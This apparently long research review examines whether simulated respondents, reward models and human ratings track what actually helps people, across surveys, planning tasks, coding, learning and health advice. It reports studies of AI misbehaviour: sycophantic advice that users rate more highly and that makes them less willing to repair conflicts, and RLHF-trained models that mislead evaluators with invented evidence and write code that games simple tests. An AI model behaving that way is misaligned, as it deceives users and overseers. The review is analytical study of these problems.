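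The recruitment website Prolific tested how much each layer of personal detail adds to simulated survey answers. Its researchers surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer topics and had an AI interviewer talk to participants. They then simulated the answers with no personal information, with demographic facts, and with those facts plus interview transcripts. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports their conclusion that simulation is useful for exploring a question and guessing the direction of the answer, but not for measuring opinion.

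Some experiments don't need an accurate picture of each person. A researcher may only want to know whether one version of a message persuades more people than another, and errors that affect both versions equally cancel out in the comparison. Shor and colleagues' review lists several successes in this kind of experiment, including models that reproduced classic findings about fairness and self-interest. However, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* cites evidence that models tend to overestimate the size of experimental effects, so they are safer for choosing which versions to try on people than for predicting how well one will work. Steve Bickley of QUT, an Australian university, sees a similar role for synthetic respondents in deciding where to direct scarce human research effort.

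### Who publishes the tests

Many of these tests come from organisations with an interest in finding that models do worse than real people. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Prolific sells access to them. Pew is a non-profit, but it runs a panel of about 10,000 randomly selected adults, and its policy is that real people answer its surveys (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

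Companies that sell synthetic respondents have an interest in showing that they work. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026) reports that the company's twins came within 0.7 points of the 2024 US popular vote for both candidates. But that result had been public since 2024, and a national total can be accurate even if the twins misrepresent every group's opinions, because errors can cancel out.

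Shor and colleagues, who work at universities, found weaknesses similar to those the polling companies reported, so the case against relying on synthetic surveys doesn't depend on the companies. Verasight also finalised its Senate forecasts before the votes came in, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Commercial interest matters more for the choice of questions and the verdict. Verasight's headline summarised a 2-point disadvantage against the polls as a flat "No", while a company that sold digital twins could have presented the same numbers as a near tie.

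### From opinions to using an agent

Synthetic surveys are most relevant to simulated users when those users fill in a questionnaire after a conversation. A model that rates an agent while playing "a retired teacher from Ohio" is doing almost the same thing as a synthetic survey respondent. If the model understates variation within a group, it will miss the few retired teachers who found the agent infuriating. If it exaggerates differences between groups, it may report that older customers dislike an agent when their real ratings hardly differ from anyone else's. Averaging the ratings over many personas won't expose either error.

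The evidence is less direct for how people behave in a conversation. Party affiliation explains much of the variation in answers to political surveys, but it has little to do with how someone returns a lamp. That depends on whether the customer has the order number, how much she is willing to type, and whether she notices that the agent has picked the wrong item. A persona prompt rarely includes these details, and a model that infers them from her age or nationality is relying on a stereotype. The model may also make little use of the persona. In the τ-bench experiment, simulated customers with Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian names and cities showed no obvious differences in language.

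The failures in surveys are still a reason for caution about personas in agent tests. Models have a great deal of published polling on what groups think, but far less material on how the same people talk to a shop's AI agent.

An easy check, used by Shor and colleagues, is to shuffle the facts in each persona and run the test again. If shuffling changes the agent's success rate with "older customers" by as much as the apparent difference between older and younger ones, the test hasn't found a difference between the groups. A stable result would rule out only this source of error, because the model could still be producing the same stereotype each time.

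## Do people prefer the answers that help them most?

People often don't prefer the answers that help them most. In an experiment called Planorama, people read two sets of instructions for answering a question and voted for the one they thought would help them more. The majority chose the more helpful set for 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Balepur and colleagues, who published the experiment in September 2025, conclude that preferences can fail to reflect what helps people. That is probably right for choices between two sensible-looking answers, but the experiment measured help too roughly to show that people were only guessing.

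### Choosing a plan, then following one

Balepur and colleagues collected 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions that take several steps to answer. They used only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong when answering directly, and corrected faulty ones by hand. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans. A plan lists what the reader should work out, in about three steps on average, without giving away any answers. In one trivia question, the reader must find out who built the castle named after a city where the author of *Species Plantarum* studied. The first plan goes from the author to the institution, then to the city, and ends with a step to "ascertain" the builder. The second plan starts with the city and has one step fewer.

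Participants saw the question with both plans in random order. They picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The software then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search tool for trivia, and had three minutes to find the answer. The researchers recorded whether participants' first answers were right and how long they took.

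The 126 participants came from university courses and online forums, and earned course credit or a dollar per question. The 12 best performers got another $50, which gave people a reason to try. Participants made 5,584 comparisons and followed plans 4,388 times, or about seven times per plan. An appendix gives averages of 9.0 for maths and 7.9 for trivia, which don't match the total. The third of participants who were never asked to vote did about as well as the others, so voting first doesn't seem to have changed how people solved the problems.

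Planorama's participants voted on which plan they thought would help, rather than which they liked, so its result can't be explained by asking people what they liked. The two questions can produce different results. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters compared advice from a specially trained model with advice from the ordinary version. The trained model had a 49.5% chance of ranking higher when raters judged by immediate preference, and a 56.3% chance when they judged by expected longer-term help.

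### Item response theory

Comparing the success rates of two plans is an unreliable way to find the more helpful one. Nobody can try both plans for the same question, because they know the answer after the first, so each plan is tested on different people. With only about seven people per plan, one plan could easily be tested on the better problem-solvers.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating each person's skill and each item's difficulty together. In its simplest form, which *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) also uses to test language models, the chance of a correct answer is

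*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*))

where *θ* is the person's skill and *b* is the item's difficulty. This is the formula that reward models use to predict votes, with skill and difficulty in place of the two answers' scores. In Planorama, an item is a question together with one of its plans. Since both plans for a question share the same question, any difference in difficulty comes from the plans.

Here is an invented example with two plans for one question:

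| Chance of a correct answer | Plan A (difficulty 0) | Plan B (difficulty −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled person (skill 1) | 73% | 88% |
| Less skilled person (skill −0.5) | 38% | 62% |

Plan B is better for both people. But if plan A happens to go to skilled people and plan B to less skilled ones, plan A will look better, with a success rate of 73% compared to 62%. Item response theory can correct for this by estimating each person's skill from their answers to many other questions.

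Planorama's version adds a number for each plan, *γ*, that describes how sharply success rises with skill:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*γ*(*b* − *θ*)))

The formula also uses the time taken, but only for correct answers, because a slow wrong answer may reflect either confusion or persistence. It predicts less time the more a person's skill exceeds the difficulty. Accuracy and time together determine a single difficulty score for each plan, and the plan with the lower score counts as more helpful.

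The relative weight of speed and accuracy therefore comes from the statistical model. Participants weren't asked whether they would rather have a fast, error-prone plan or a slow, safe one. The main result doesn't depend on this weighting, since Balepur and colleagues reached the same conclusion using accuracy alone, time alone, or simple averages.

### Votes, judges, agents and reward models

The researchers compared several ways of predicting which plan helped people more. They asked GPT-4o to judge the plans, had a GPT-4o agent follow them with similar tools, and scored them with six reward models. These are the shares of questions on which each method picked the plan that helped people more, with ties counted as half right:

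| Method | Maths | Trivia | All 300 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants' majority vote | 52.0% | 55.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Success of the GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% | 52.3–55.3% |

With 150 questions, a result of 52.0% has a 95% interval of about 44% to 60%. The interval for the vote on all 300 questions is 48% to 59%. So the majority may have done no better than guessing, or it may have been right nearly six times out of ten.

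Balepur and colleagues describe all these methods as close to random, but that slightly understates the performance of the agent, whose interval over all 300 questions is 54% to 66%. The agent's 6-point lead over the vote has a margin of error of about 8 points, so we can't be confident that it was better. Still, trying out a plan may reveal problems that are hard to see by reading it, even when a program does the trying. GPT-4o's lead of under 4 points over the participants is too small to support the researchers' suggestion that outsiders may judge plans with less bias than the people who have to use them.

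The reward models predicted participants' votes better than they predicted which plan helped the GPT-4o agent. They agreed with the participants' majority on 53% to 67% of questions, depending on the model and subject, which makes sense because developers usually train reward models on votes. At predicting which plan helped the agent, they did worse than a coin toss, scoring 39% to 43% in maths and 35% to 43% in trivia. In trivia, this is likely because the reward models and GPT-4o as judge tended to favour plans with more steps, while the agent did better with fewer. Any two of the six reward models agreed with each other on at least 73% of questions, so their results shouldn't be counted as six independent confirmations.

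These are old models, and GPT-4o was judging plans for questions it had failed to answer by itself. A current model might do better. More recent evidence is discouraging, but it concerns satisfaction rather than helpfulness. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalised research assistants, found that language models were unreliable at predicting whether real users would be satisfied. Showing the models six examples didn't make them more accurate than showing them none.

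### Seven people per plan

The experiment's results on which plan helped more are uncertain. Suppose 90% of people succeed with one plan and 80% with the other. If seven people try each plan and a coin toss settles ties, the better plan will win only 69% of the time, so even someone who could always spot the better plan would match the experiment's results only that often.

We can work backwards from this. If people choose correctly with probability *q*, and the experiment's verdict is correct with probability *a*, they will agree with probability

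*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

as long as their errors are unrelated. With *a* at 69%, the observed agreement of 53.8% implies that people chose the better plan about 60% of the time. Taking the interval around 53.8% into account, the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. So people may have been choosing at random, or they may have had a moderate ability to choose well that the experiment couldn't detect.

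The 69% is only an illustration. The real verdicts are also based on time, which should make them more reliable, but many pairs of plans may differ by less than 10 points, which would make them less reliable. We know the verdicts aren't pure noise, because if they were, the agent's success could have matched them 60% of the time only by luck.

Balepur and colleagues ran several checks, but none establishes how reliable the verdicts are. They ran the estimation five times on the same data and got identical verdicts, which shows only that the computation is stable. They also fitted the model to the first 80% of each person's answers and predicted the rest. It predicted accuracy almost as well as before, but time much less well. A model could predict accuracy well using only each person's skill and each question's difficulty, with no information about which plan is better.

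The researchers also sorted each pair into a better and a worse plan by people's results. The better plans had clearly higher success rates and shorter times, but sorting this way would produce a gap even if the plans were identical. If two groups of seven people toss coins, one group will usually get more heads by chance.

A more informative check would be to split the participants into two halves, find the more helpful plan separately in each half, and count how often the halves agree. The study doesn't report this, but someone else could calculate it from the public data. A new experiment could also use more people. It would need about 40 per plan to identify the better plan 90% of the time when the success rates are 90% and 80%. The original user study cost $4,000, so a company that trains language models could afford a larger one.

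### Did people do better with the plan they chose?

A majority vote could fail even if everyone chose well for themselves. Some people might work faster with a detailed plan and others with a brief one, and each might know which suits them. Planorama can test whether they do because the software assigned plans at random, so people followed the plan they had picked about half the time and the one they had rejected otherwise.

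Accuracy and speed were mostly the same in both cases. This comparison uses averages over many attempts, so it doesn't depend on noisy verdicts about which plan was better for each question.

But the test can only detect fairly large differences. If roughly two-thirds of the 4,388 attempts came from people who had voted, and four in five first answers were right, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points in each subject. The difference we should expect is

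(2*q* − 1) × average gap between the plans

where *q* is again the chance of choosing the better one. If the plans' success rates typically differ by 10 points and people choose correctly 60% of the time, they will do only 2 points better with their chosen plan, which is too little to detect. If they choose correctly 90% of the time, the difference will be 8 points, which should have shown up.

So it's unlikely that people were very good at choosing between plans that differed a lot. It's harder to judge how well they chose between nearly equal plans, and many pairs may have been nearly equal, because the same model wrote both plans and the researchers checked their quality. Choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers does the voter little harm. But developers train models on many thousands of votes, and this can do harm if the votes consistently favour a style that doesn't help.

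Participants could recognise a plainly bad plan. The researchers included checks in which one plan was clearly wrong, and excluded only seven people for failing these or similar checks during the task. Preference data used in training also include plainly wrong answers, so votes may be more useful for training than Planorama's results suggest.

### The basketball question

On 129 of the 300 questions, most participants preferred the less helpful plan. The published percentages imply that most preferred the more helpful plan on 152 questions and that the other 19 were ties.

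One of the 129 asks how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games and makes four free throws and five two-pointers in each. The plan that most people chose works with totals. Free throws account for 60 points and two-pointers for 150, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, and so three per game. The other plan divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers. That leaves 9 points, or three three-pointers.

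Everyone who followed the per-game plan got the answer right on the first try, compared with 30% of those who worked with totals. The per-game numbers are small enough to work with mentally, while the totals leave more room for mistakes. Balepur and colleagues' own summary of the totals plan, for example, omits the division by three. They suggest that people chose the totals plan because it resembled the common advice to add things up before dividing.

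In another case, the two plans for a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works differed by only a few words. One told people to look for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second, but five of those who used it typed the phrase into the search tool and got the page for *John Carter*, a famous flop. This would have been hard to foresee without knowing how the search tool worked.

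These explanations are plausible, but the researchers found them after they knew the results. If the experiment's verdicts are wrong about 30% of the time, dozens of the 129 apparent mistakes aren't mistakes, and an inventive reader could explain those too. The basketball result is among the more convincing because a gap between 30% and 100% would be unusual even with seven people per plan, but it is still one case selected from many.

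Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts that used the least helpful plans, apparently half by people and half by the agent, judging from the study design. They found that most failures came from carrying out a valid step badly.

In one case, a person had to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by a price, and counted six letters instead of seven. Training a model only to write correct plans wouldn't prevent mistakes like this. But people can miscount with any plan, so these mistakes also add noise to the verdicts.

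### What sways a choice

If votes don't track help closely, something else must influence them. Balepur and colleagues tested five simple features of a plan: the number of steps, the words per step, the overlap with the question's wording, the variety of the vocabulary, and a readability score. They calculated how much of the variation in votes and in help these features could explain together (the adjusted R²):

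| Variation explained | Maths | Trivia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants' votes | 12% | 14% |
| Preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models | 37% | 58% |
| Help to participants | −2% | 5% |
| Help to the GPT-4o agent | 0% | 3% |

The small negative number means the features were of no use. Simple features explained some of the participants' votes, but much more of the models' preferences. The low figures for help are harder to interpret, because noisy verdicts would lower them even if the features mattered.

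People preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step, and in trivia, shorter plans did help more. They also preferred trivia plans that repeated words from the question, and maths plans with a repetitive vocabulary, which may have looked well organised. Neither feature reliably predicted how much a plan helped.

On the Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena), people lean the other way on length. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 votes from 2024 and 2025, using a language model to score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. They then estimated how an average voter would choose between two answers that differed in only one respect:

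| Difference between the answers | How often the first one wins |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |

One standard deviation here means an answer roughly three times as long, which is a big difference. Still, an answer with some errors can make up for them with voters by being longer. Voters punish serious errors much more heavily, which fits with Planorama, where participants could reject a clearly wrong plan.

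The two groups probably had opposite preferences about length because they used the answers differently. Planorama's participants had to carry out the plan within three minutes, so a long one meant more work. Arena's visitors may only have had to read the answer, and a long one can look thorough. A developer therefore can't correct votes by penalising length equally everywhere. Tastes also vary between people. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of voters prefer shorter answers, and that 42% prefer answers without a table even though the average voter slightly favours one.

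Reward models can add biases that voters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models and three language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The language model judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. Lists were an exception, as people chose them nearly as often as the reward models did.

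Some of that disagreement must be chance, since two more opinions could easily overturn a majority among three people. But chance wouldn't make the models lean so consistently towards flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the overall disagreement to 32.5% by training reward models on extra examples in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse.

Models differ in which features of an answer they favour. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), all four automatic judges favoured answers with more diverse citations, and more strongly than people did, although the judges couldn't open the cited sources. Two of them also strongly favoured longer answers, but length barely affected the judgements of the only trained reward model among the four.

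### Whose choices did Planorama measure?

Planorama's participants chose between plans before trying either one, as people usually do in preference training, so the experiment fairly tests that method. We can't tell from it whether people could identify the more helpful plan after using one. Participants answered questions faster and more accurately with practice, but the study doesn't report whether they also got better at choosing plans.

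The tasks were also short, and each had one right answer. This made help easy to score, but most of what people ask an assistant for isn't like this, so evidence from other kinds of task is needed to show how general the gap is. People may also want more from a plan than speed and accuracy. Someone might reasonably choose a slower method because it's more pleasant or because they want to understand it, and calling that choice a mistake could be seen as paternalistic.

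Balepur and colleagues describe the participants as English-speaking but don't break down the results by language background, so the experiment can't show whether the gap between preference and help is larger for non-native speakers or for speakers of particular dialects. Language background may affect the gap. The maths questions averaged 50 words, and someone who reads English slowly has less of the three minutes left for the calculation. The researchers also found that trivia plans with complex instructions, such as the one with "ascertain", separated strong from weak problem-solvers especially sharply. A good problem-solver who doesn't know the word would struggle with that plan too, and the statistical model would underestimate their skill.

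The plan that helps most can also differ between people, even though the experiment treats one plan per question as more helpful for everyone. Suppose plan A has a difficulty of 0 and a *γ* of 2, while plan B has a difficulty of −0.2 and a *γ* of 0.5. Plan B counts as more helpful because its difficulty is lower. A person with a skill of −1 does better with plan B, succeeding 40% of the time instead of 12%. But a person with a skill of 1 does better with plan A, succeeding 88% of the time instead of 65%. If she votes for plan A, the experiment will count her vote as a preference for the less helpful plan.

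## Does the same gap appear in coding, study, health and personal advice?

A similar gap appears in all four fields, but the studies compared outcomes with different kinds of judgement. In some, people predicted how much something would help. In others, researchers recorded what people chose while they worked, or asked for a rating afterwards. The evidence is strongest for software developers' sense of their own speed and for advice that takes the user's side. People's judgements sometimes matched the results, usually when they had already seen the result or could easily check it.

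### Developers who expected to be faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial in early 2025. Each developer listed real problems to fix in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each problem would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each.

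| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown is only just statistically significant. But even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. After many hours of using the tools, the developers had changed their estimate by only four points.

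The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. But they were wrong about the effect of AI. One likely reason is that they never saw how long the same task took both with and without AI. Each developer did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI. If task times typically vary by a factor of two, the averages of two sets of eight tasks will differ by about a third through chance alone, so nobody could reliably notice a 19% slowdown from their own experience.

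Chance doesn't explain why the estimates favoured AI, though. Becker and colleagues consider whether developers traded speed for ease, since some said that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and doing nothing visible. The researchers class the evidence for this explanation as unclear. If it's right, the developers mistook less effort for less time, though they could still reasonably prefer working with AI because it was easier.

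The slowdown itself is out of date. It came from early-2025 models and from large, mature projects that the developers knew very well, where an assistant can help least. In a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures a poor guide to the real effect.

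The experiment's main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them unaided. A participant in the first trial describes the same habit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI saves the most time, so the true saving is probably larger than the measured one. By early 2026, developers who wanted AI were probably right that it made them faster. But that may be because the tools had improved, and the follow-up doesn't show that developers had become better at judging how much AI helps them.

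Their estimates have grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When the questions asked about the value of their work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times. A person can be much faster at a task that was hardly worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project didn't need. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both were overstating the gain.

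### Memory aids and maths practice

Before Planorama, Balepur studied students' predictions in *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024). In that study, 45 students used a flashcard app and memory aids written by a language model to learn difficult English words for a graduate admissions exam. A typical aid is that "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind.

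A student who typed the wrong definition saw one of two aids for the word and rated it from 1 to 5. The card then came back until the student got it right, and the app counted the attempts. After a correct answer, the student could see both aids and pick the one that would help most. This gave the researchers three ways to decide which aid was better:

| Comparison | Agreement | Pairs compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
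| Ratings and side-by-side votes | 67.5% | 80 |
| Ratings and speed of learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Side-by-side votes and speed of learning | 40.7% | 59 |

For individual students, the correlation between their rating of an aid and the number of attempts they needed was −0.06. It would have been strongly negative if the ratings predicted which aids helped. The researchers conclude that students can't fully predict what helps them learn.

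The samples are small, however. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for agreement between votes and learning runs from 28% to 53%, so the votes may have been no worse than chance. As in Planorama, each pair had too few results to show reliably which aid was better. The number of attempts also depends on the word's difficulty and the student's memory, which would hide a modest relationship between votes and learning. And the app measured learning within a single study session, so an aid that worked slowly but lasted for months would count as worse.

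A larger experiment did measure later learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. An ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48%, and a tutoring version with safeguards for learning raised them by 127%. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, though they didn't think they had learned less. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

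Practice scores probably misled the students because AI had helped to produce them. Completed exercises reflect the work of the student and the assistant together, even though they look like quick, objective feedback on the student. With the memory aids, by contrast, the student had to recall the word alone.

### Choices made while working

A choice made during a task might be better evidence than a forecast, because the person has a real problem to solve. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. One group worked without AI and averaged 400 seconds per task. The others each had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

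| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |

Programmers worked faster with the larger CodeLlama model but not with the smaller one, yet they accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and rated it less helpful. They complained that it ignored the surrounding code and sometimes used the wrong programming language. Its chat version took about ten seconds to answer, twice as long as the others, which seems to have annoyed people without measurably slowing them down.

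Mozannar and colleagues' data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that preferences don't correlate with performance. Neither the difference between 5% and 9% nor the differences in copying are statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had both the highest acceptance rate and the largest time saving, and with so few models, one model out of order can eliminate a correlation. The study does show that programmers can fail to favour a model that makes them faster. Chat users finished tasks 22.8% sooner with the larger CodeLlama than with the smaller one, with a confidence interval of 2.8% to 38.7%.

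The most encouraging result comes from what happened after programmers accepted a suggestion. People often accept code just to see it properly laid out, and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than code from the smaller one, which matches the time savings. A minute is long enough to read a few lines and perhaps run them. (Some of this could be selection, because programmers who accept only one suggestion in 20 may be picking the best ones.)

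In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people who were representative of the UK population. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. But the researchers found no lasting improvement in their well-being compared with people who had a casual conversation with the model. A developer who counted followed advice as a success would therefore have counted most of these conversations as successes, even though they brought no measurable lasting benefit to well-being. The advice may still have been good, since a useful tip about a job application might not affect how someone feels weeks later.

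### Advice that takes the user's side

In the studies so far, people's judgements were mostly unrelated to what helped. Flattering advice is worse, because people rate it more highly and it also moves their judgement in what is probably the wrong direction. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments on this.

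In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict adapted from a web forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read either a reply that took their side or one that disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. These are the differences between the flattering and disapproving versions, in points on a seven-point scale:

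| | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In one of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the reply lower when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

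Participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, which is the closest thing to a measure of their conduct. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering reply. The difference is large, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

Whether flattery left people worse off depends on who was at fault. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict is some evidence that an apology was due. In people's own conflicts, only the participant described what happened, and some may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery discouraging apologies and how much from disapproval encouraging them. All the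 participants lived in the US and were fluent in English, so the size of the effect could differ where people expect advisers to be more or less direct.

These limits don't affect the main point about ratings. The researchers assigned the replies at random, and the better-rated version made people more certain of themselves in all three experiments. A developer who saw only the ratings would choose the flattering model. Since the same people gave the ratings and made the judgements, differences between raters and users can't explain the conflict.

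### Satisfied patients and informed patients

In health care, patient satisfaction can fall while other measures improve. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot in connection with a doctor's visit. Of these patients, 83.3% were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of the others, and as a group they found communication with the doctor less smooth. Yet the doctors thought these patients were better prepared and explained themselves more clearly. Medical records showed no material difference in follow-through.

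The researchers suggest that the chatbot raised expectations that the visit didn't always meet, which would partly explain patients' lower satisfaction. Patients also said they were less likely to follow the recommendations, but the records showed no such drop. None of these measures shows whether the patients became healthier.

Expectations also affect which medical advice people accept. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India read conversations with medical chatbots and judged the advice. Many expected medical advice to end in a treatment, and took a recommendation to rest as a failure to help. One asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor and leave without a tablet. Preferences also differed by level of education. The study measured no health outcomes, but it suggests that training a chatbot on user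 votes could lead it to recommend unnecessary medicine, and that the result would depend on who voted.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, led by researchers at Oxford, that tested whether chatbots helped people make medical decisions. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public ten descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or waiting. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

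| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. The researchers also had language models play the patients, but these simulated conversations didn't predict the failures that occurred with real people.

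The trial extends the concern about simulated customers to health, where mistakes are more serious. Patients have to decide which symptoms to mention and then pick out the important part of the answer, and real people had trouble with both. A language model playing the patient probably does both too easily because it can interpret the medical terms. The trial used old chatbots, and newer ones may generate better questions, but that wouldn't make the simulated patients more realistic.

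### Wrong answers that look right

Ratings by people who only read an answer are the furthest removed from its effects, and they can become less accurate when developers train a model on them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after preference training. One model chose between two answers to questions about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements.

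| What the training rewarded | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored highly | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Answers that a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments scored highly | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs that passed the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

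The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The 58.5% error rate in the second row is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The trained model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments.

The programming result shows how this can happen even when people can check an answer. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and the tests were simple. The researchers imitated this by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. Training then produced programs that passed the checks people usually made but failed on harder cases. The programs were also harder to read.

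The models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date. Tight time limits also made the evaluators' job harder. Cheng and colleagues later found a related problem with flattering advice, where readers had no time limit but also no test they could run.

### Knowing what one wants

All these studies assume that people know what they base their judgements on. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested this with 50 people who regularly write emails at work. Participants read descriptions of 15 pairs of emails and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft for. The emails differed in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by importance.

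Participants ranked urgency first, but it had no measurable effect on their choices. Effort had the strongest effect, with a correlation of 0.597 across the 16 emails. The study compares two kinds of preference, rankings and choices, but does not measure outcomes such as better emails or time saved. The choices were hypothetical, since nobody received a draft.

Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion. Participants gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so they considered them almost equally important. A rule that weighted the factors by participants' own rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, and one that weighted them by their effect on choices predicted 61.3%. The difference is about 27 choices out of 750, and the second rule had an advantage because its weights came from the same choices it was tested on.

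Participants gave a reason immediately after each choice, and 20.3% of those reasons mentioned urgency. When they looked back at the end, 66% of participants mentioned it. Some increase is to be expected, because the first figure is a share of reasons and the second is a share of people, each of whom gave 15 reasons but only one reflection. But people may also partly reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and a deadline is a more respectable reason for wanting help than not feeling like writing.

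### When judgements match results

No study here directly varied the conditions for good judgement, so the best evidence comes from comparing studies. Experience with the task doesn't seem to be enough. METR's developers had years of it and still misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. Lai and colleagues found that people who used AI more often didn't understand their own preferences any better. But experience did help METR's developers predict how long a task would take, probably because they found out whether each guess was right when they finished the task.

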